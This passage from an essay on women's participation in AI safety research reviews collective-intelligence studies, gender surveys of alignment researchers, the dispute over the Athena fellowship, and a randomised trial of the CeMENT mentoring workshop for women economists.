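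Credé and Howardson argued that the evidence for *c* was insufficient, and the original researchers defended their finding in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018). *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a much larger analysis, combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for *c*. The share of women still predicted performance, again through social perceptiveness, but how well a group worked together mattered most, followed by its members' skill and then its make-up.

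Woolley took part in that analysis too, so it doesn't settle whether independent teams would find the same. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) have since revised the theory. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, they analysed the same number of studies and groups and favoured a model with three components (memory, attention and reasoning). They acknowledge a continuing debate about what collective intelligence consists of.

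Even if *c* is real, it may have little bearing on research. It appears fairly reliably in well-structured tasks but not in ill-structured ones, and deciding which dangers from AI deserve study, or how to test for one that nobody has seen yet, is very ill structured. The groups in these experiments also met for only a few hours, whereas a research team may work together for years.

A team leader who takes this literature seriously should start with how meetings run. In the original study, groups that shared speaking turns more evenly tended to have a higher *c*. This was the strongest correlation with *c*, although Woolley and colleagues measured speaking turns in only some of the groups. They also didn't control who spoke, so groups may share the conversation more evenly because they are working well. But letting everyone speak takes little effort, and it would help any women who currently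 find it hard to do so.

### Do women in these fields hold different views?

Another argument is that women would study different problems or notice different dangers. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than male ones to think alignment is about controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want the field to draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to think an alignment researcher needs a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

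AE Studio calls these differences meaningful and suggests recruiting more well-qualified women. But only about 13 women took part, so two or three people could account for a slight difference. AE Studio also compared many groups on many questions without deciding beforehand which comparisons mattered, and such a search will produce some differences by chance. More than 55% of all the researchers agreed to some extent that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, so women don't seem to be alone in that view.

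The interests of MATS applicants, a much larger group, fit the same pattern. In 2024, women who applied leaned towards governance and also towards cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. But someone can prefer to work on cooperation without believing that coexistence is the right aim.

Older evidence suggests that women in machine learning cared more about safety than their male colleagues did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading conferences. Respondents rated whether AI safety should have more or less priority, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Men's answers averaged 0.48 points lower than everyone else's, after accounting for familiarity with safety, country and type of employer. That gap is about half the distance between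 "more" and "much more".

The comparison group probably included only about 25 women and others, since 284 people answered the question and 91% of the survey's respondents were men. Men also gave lower importance ratings to AI governance issues in general, including data privacy and bias in hiring, so some of the gap could come from men choosing lower numbers whatever the topic. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people worked on safety, so its results may not hold for researchers now.

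If the difference was real, it strengthens the talent argument more than the argument about perspectives, because women in machine learning would have been unusually promising recruits for AI safety. But the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey five years later were about as male as the conference authors in the 2019 sample, so the field doesn't seem to have benefited from women's greater interest.

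Women's experience may help with some topics and not others. The five-year researcher who commented on Athena thought it made no difference to what she called fundamental work, such as interpretability or decision theory. She expected it to help a lot with applied work, such as training a model on the judgements of people who disagree with one another. This seems right, because a test of whether a model conceals its goals should give the same result whoever runs it, while the choice of whose judgements a model should learn from depends partly on values.

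Even then, it may be simpler to recruit directly for the missing knowledge. One reader suggested that women would bring new ideas mainly because more of them come from biology and psychology. Another replied that Athena should then favour applicants from those subjects. Athena encouraged people with non-traditional backgrounds to apply, but it also asked for research or technical experience. A fellowship for psychologists of either sex would bring in the same expertise, and probably many women.

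### Values in estimates of existential risk

Values have more influence in existential-risk research, because researchers have to decide what would count as a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field's dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian, takes these values from a small, unrepresentative group. This approach combines transhumanism (the view that enhanced or digital beings could have better lives than ours), the aim of creating as much total well-being as possible, and the belief that the far future matters more than the present.

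According to Cremer and Kemp, these values affect the research at three points:

1. **Definition.** In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would then be in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.
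2. **Estimates.** The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Reporters often treat this as the chance of extinction, but it also covers other ways of losing humanity's potential, and what counts as a loss depends on what one values.
3. **Recommendations.** Someone who thinks humanity must eventually build very advanced AI will tend to recommend research to make it safe. Someone without that goal may prefer to delay or stop it.

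Cremer and Kemp recommend a more diverse field and more public say in which risks are worth taking. They concede that an unusual view may still be correct, but argue that nobody can be sure which moral view is right, so it is dangerous to let one small group's view shape decisions for everyone.

The argument is persuasive about definitions, but it has little to do with women as such. The closest evidence about gender is a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. A man who rejects the techno-utopian outlook might change the field's assumptions more than a woman who shares it. The argument also matters less for extinction, which people with very different values agree is bad. Jehn and colleagues' definitions mention collapse and dictatorship but not technological maturity, which suggests that the field's usage may already be broader than Bostrom's.

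### The dispute over Athena

When Claire Short, Athena's founder, announced the programme in November 2023, she argued that diverse teams find more innovative solutions, that women benefit from all-women programmes, and that policymakers need advice from a wider range of experts. She cited four sources.

A reader called Larks checked all four and found little support in any of them:

- A 2014 magazine article was supposed to show that knowledge advances as more women enter a science. It mostly gave examples of male researchers overlooking women's needs, such as how drugs and seat belts affect their bodies. Larks doubted that this applied to interpretability, since AI systems are neither male nor female.
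- A study of an all-female software project had seven participants and no control group. The researcher took part in the project.
- A study of a programme for women in science had 74 participants and again no control group. Its main result was that they liked the programme and said it made them more likely to work in science. The only specific student it described as changing subject had moved from biology to exercise physiology.
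- A web page about women in public life quoted Oxfam, a charity, without linking to any research.

Athena had presented these studies in its announcement as reasons to expect the programme to work, so their weakness made Larks less optimistic about it. Larks would not have objected if Athena had said only that some women like women-only programmes and that offering one would help with recruitment.

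One reader defended the seat-belt example by arguing that half of the people AI affects will be women, and that a mostly male team might overlook something that matters more to women. That is plausible for products that people use directly. It is harder to see how it applies to research on whether an AI system could escape its developers' control, since an escape would endanger everyone.

Short replied that she regretted emphasising the papers, which she had meant as background, not proof. The programme rested mainly on her interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism. Interviews are a reasonable basis for designing a programme because they show what participants might need, though they can't show that the programme will meet those needs.

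Several people agreed with Larks about the studies and still supported Athena. One had upvoted the criticism but thought the programme worthwhile because of the talent argument, and worried that it would look unwelcoming if the most popular comment on a post about diversity was critical. The critics had shown that the announcement's case for Athena was poor, but they hadn't shown that the programme was a bad idea, and the talent argument doesn't depend on any of the four sources.

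Short wrote that the results would be self-evident. Another reader then asked her to say beforehand what would count as success or failure, perhaps by setting up a prediction market. This was a good suggestion, since almost any result can look encouraging to people who choose the measure afterwards.

### What Athena achieved

Athena's first round began in early 2024 with a week in Oxford, followed by two months of remote mentoring. In her first funding request, on the donation site Manifund, Short listed weekly one-hour meetings between each fellow and her mentor, training in research methods, and help finding a research group afterwards. The programme was meant to make qualified women feel more welcome and connect them with researchers. A grant had covered part of the cost, and Short was seeking the rest to bring more participants to Oxford and pay the people who ran the programme.

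Short reported in a second request on Manifund, in 2024, that the round had 12 mentors and 13 fellows, and that more than 25 people came to Oxford, including speakers who joined during the week. Feedback from surveys before, during and after the programme was positive overall, and some fellows had gone on to MATS or similar programmes.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked what evidence there was that Athena had made a difference, since fellows who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short said she hadn't asked about this directly and wasn't sure asking was the best way to find out. The closest survey question was whether Athena would give participants advantages they couldn't find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said to some extent, and one said Athena was good but so were other fellowships.

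This is encouraging, but it relies on predictions by women who had already chosen Athena over their alternatives. Asking them afterwards would be better but still unreliable, because people seldom know what would have happened otherwise. It would be best to compare participants with similar women who applied and didn't get a place, ideally because they lost a lottery.

A programme of this size would need years to show clearly whether it works. Even if Athena raised the share of comparable women who find work in AI safety from 30% to 50%, which would be impressive, a trial would need about 90 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At 13 fellows a round, Athena would need seven rounds to fill its group. It would therefore be unfair to blame Short for not proving that the first round worked, although she could have started collecting the data.

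A more immediate problem was that the second round had no funding when Short posted the request. Manifund reopened the request to donations that autumn. Athena was still recruiting in 2025, when *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* (2025), a listing with AI-generated text, advertised ten weeks of remote mentoring and a one-week retreat. No results from the later rounds seem to be public.

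Athena is also small compared with the general programmes. In MATS's summer 2026 cohort, 30 women met the mentors' standard, more than twice the number of fellows in Athena's first round. If Athena mainly prepares women for programmes like MATS, its effect on the field depends on how many of them would have been rejected, or never applied, without it. Reforms to the large programmes could reach more women, but they have no proven effect either. MATS saw no dramatic change in women's results after it centralised its reviews and partly blinded them.

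### Hackathons and networks

Short events reach many more people. In 2025 Apart Research, a non-profit that runs AI safety research competitions, organised a Women in AI Safety hackathon to mark International Women's Day. According to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*, more than 350 people took part worldwide. They had a little over a weekend to write a research paper on interpretability, social science or public education.

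42AI, a student group at a programming school in Paris, hosted one of the sites. Fifteen people there submitted five papers, on subjects including bias in CV screening, safeguards for medical chatbots and detecting AI-generated text. Most of them were attempting a research paper for the first time, so the hackathon is a good introduction for people new to research. However, nobody appears to have reported how many participants later took a course, joined a fellowship or found a job, so the figure of 350 shows interest in the event but doesn't measure its effect on the field.

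Women's networks may do more for women who are already in the field. *Women in AI Safety*, by the course provider BlueDot Impact, describes an evening of "speed friending" that BlueDot held with a group called Women in AI Safety London. Women talked in pairs, changing partners every seven minutes for an hour, and were then free to mingle. Someone who is usually the only woman at her lab meetings could meet eight others in that hour.

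Such an evening could help women feel less isolated, and they might learn which mentors to avoid. It can't change how men behave at other events, because men don't attend it. It also may not lead to many jobs while men hold most of the senior posts. No outcome figures are available for this event, though a trial would be excessive for a social evening.

### A randomised trial in economics

Economists have tested a comparable programme in a randomised trial. CeMENT is a two-day mentoring workshop for women in junior academic posts, run by a committee of the American Economic Association. Small groups discuss one another's research with senior economists from similar fields and get advice on matters such as publishing and tenure. More women applied than the workshop could take, so the organisers chose among them at random. The women who missed out formed a control group, which should have been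 as able and ambitious on average as the women who got in.

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported the interim results. Five years after the 2004 workshop, its participants had on average three more publications than the control group and 0.4 more grants from two major US government funders. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. These are large effects for two days of mentoring, but they come from a single cohort. The 2004 and 2006 cohorts combined showed smaller benefits three years after their workshops.

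The benefits seem to have lasted. In a follow-up published in 2020, Ginther, Currie and colleagues found that women who had attended were more likely than the control group to have stayed in academia. They were also more likely to have tenure at one of the world's 50 highest-ranked institutions for economics.

CeMENT is good evidence that a short programme can help women stay and advance. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because every participant already had an academic post. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a workshop for women in their first research jobs, rather than a hackathon or a course for newcomers. The result therefore fits the talent argument, in which keeping experienced women is also a priority.

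The trial compared women who attended a women's workshop with women who attended none, so it doesn't show that such a programme has to exclude men. A mixed workshop might have helped just as much. AI safety would struggle to copy the format if the mentors had to be senior women, because the few there are would lose research time to mentoring everyone else.

### Small changes to events

Organisers could also make cheap changes to ordinary events, but few of these have much evidence behind them. Badges that state people's roles have the strongest evidence, although the result of the study of hospital residents in Boston could have been due to chance. Badges would work best if everyone wore one, because a badge that only women wore would draw attention to people's doubts about them.

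The experiment at the German animal-behaviour congress found no benefit from giving a woman the first question after a talk, an approach that had once looked promising. Conduct policies have some support from NeurIPS, but they do little about honest mistakes over who someone is.

Structured introductions seem a more promising way to prevent such mistakes, though nobody appears to have tested them at these fields' events. If organisers pair people at random and ask each to describe a project, nobody has to guess who the researchers are. A shy newcomer gets the same seven minutes as a confident one, and doesn't have to wonder whether her partner asked to meet her for reasons other than her research. The format could also include men, who make most of the wrong guesses simply because they are most of the people in the room.
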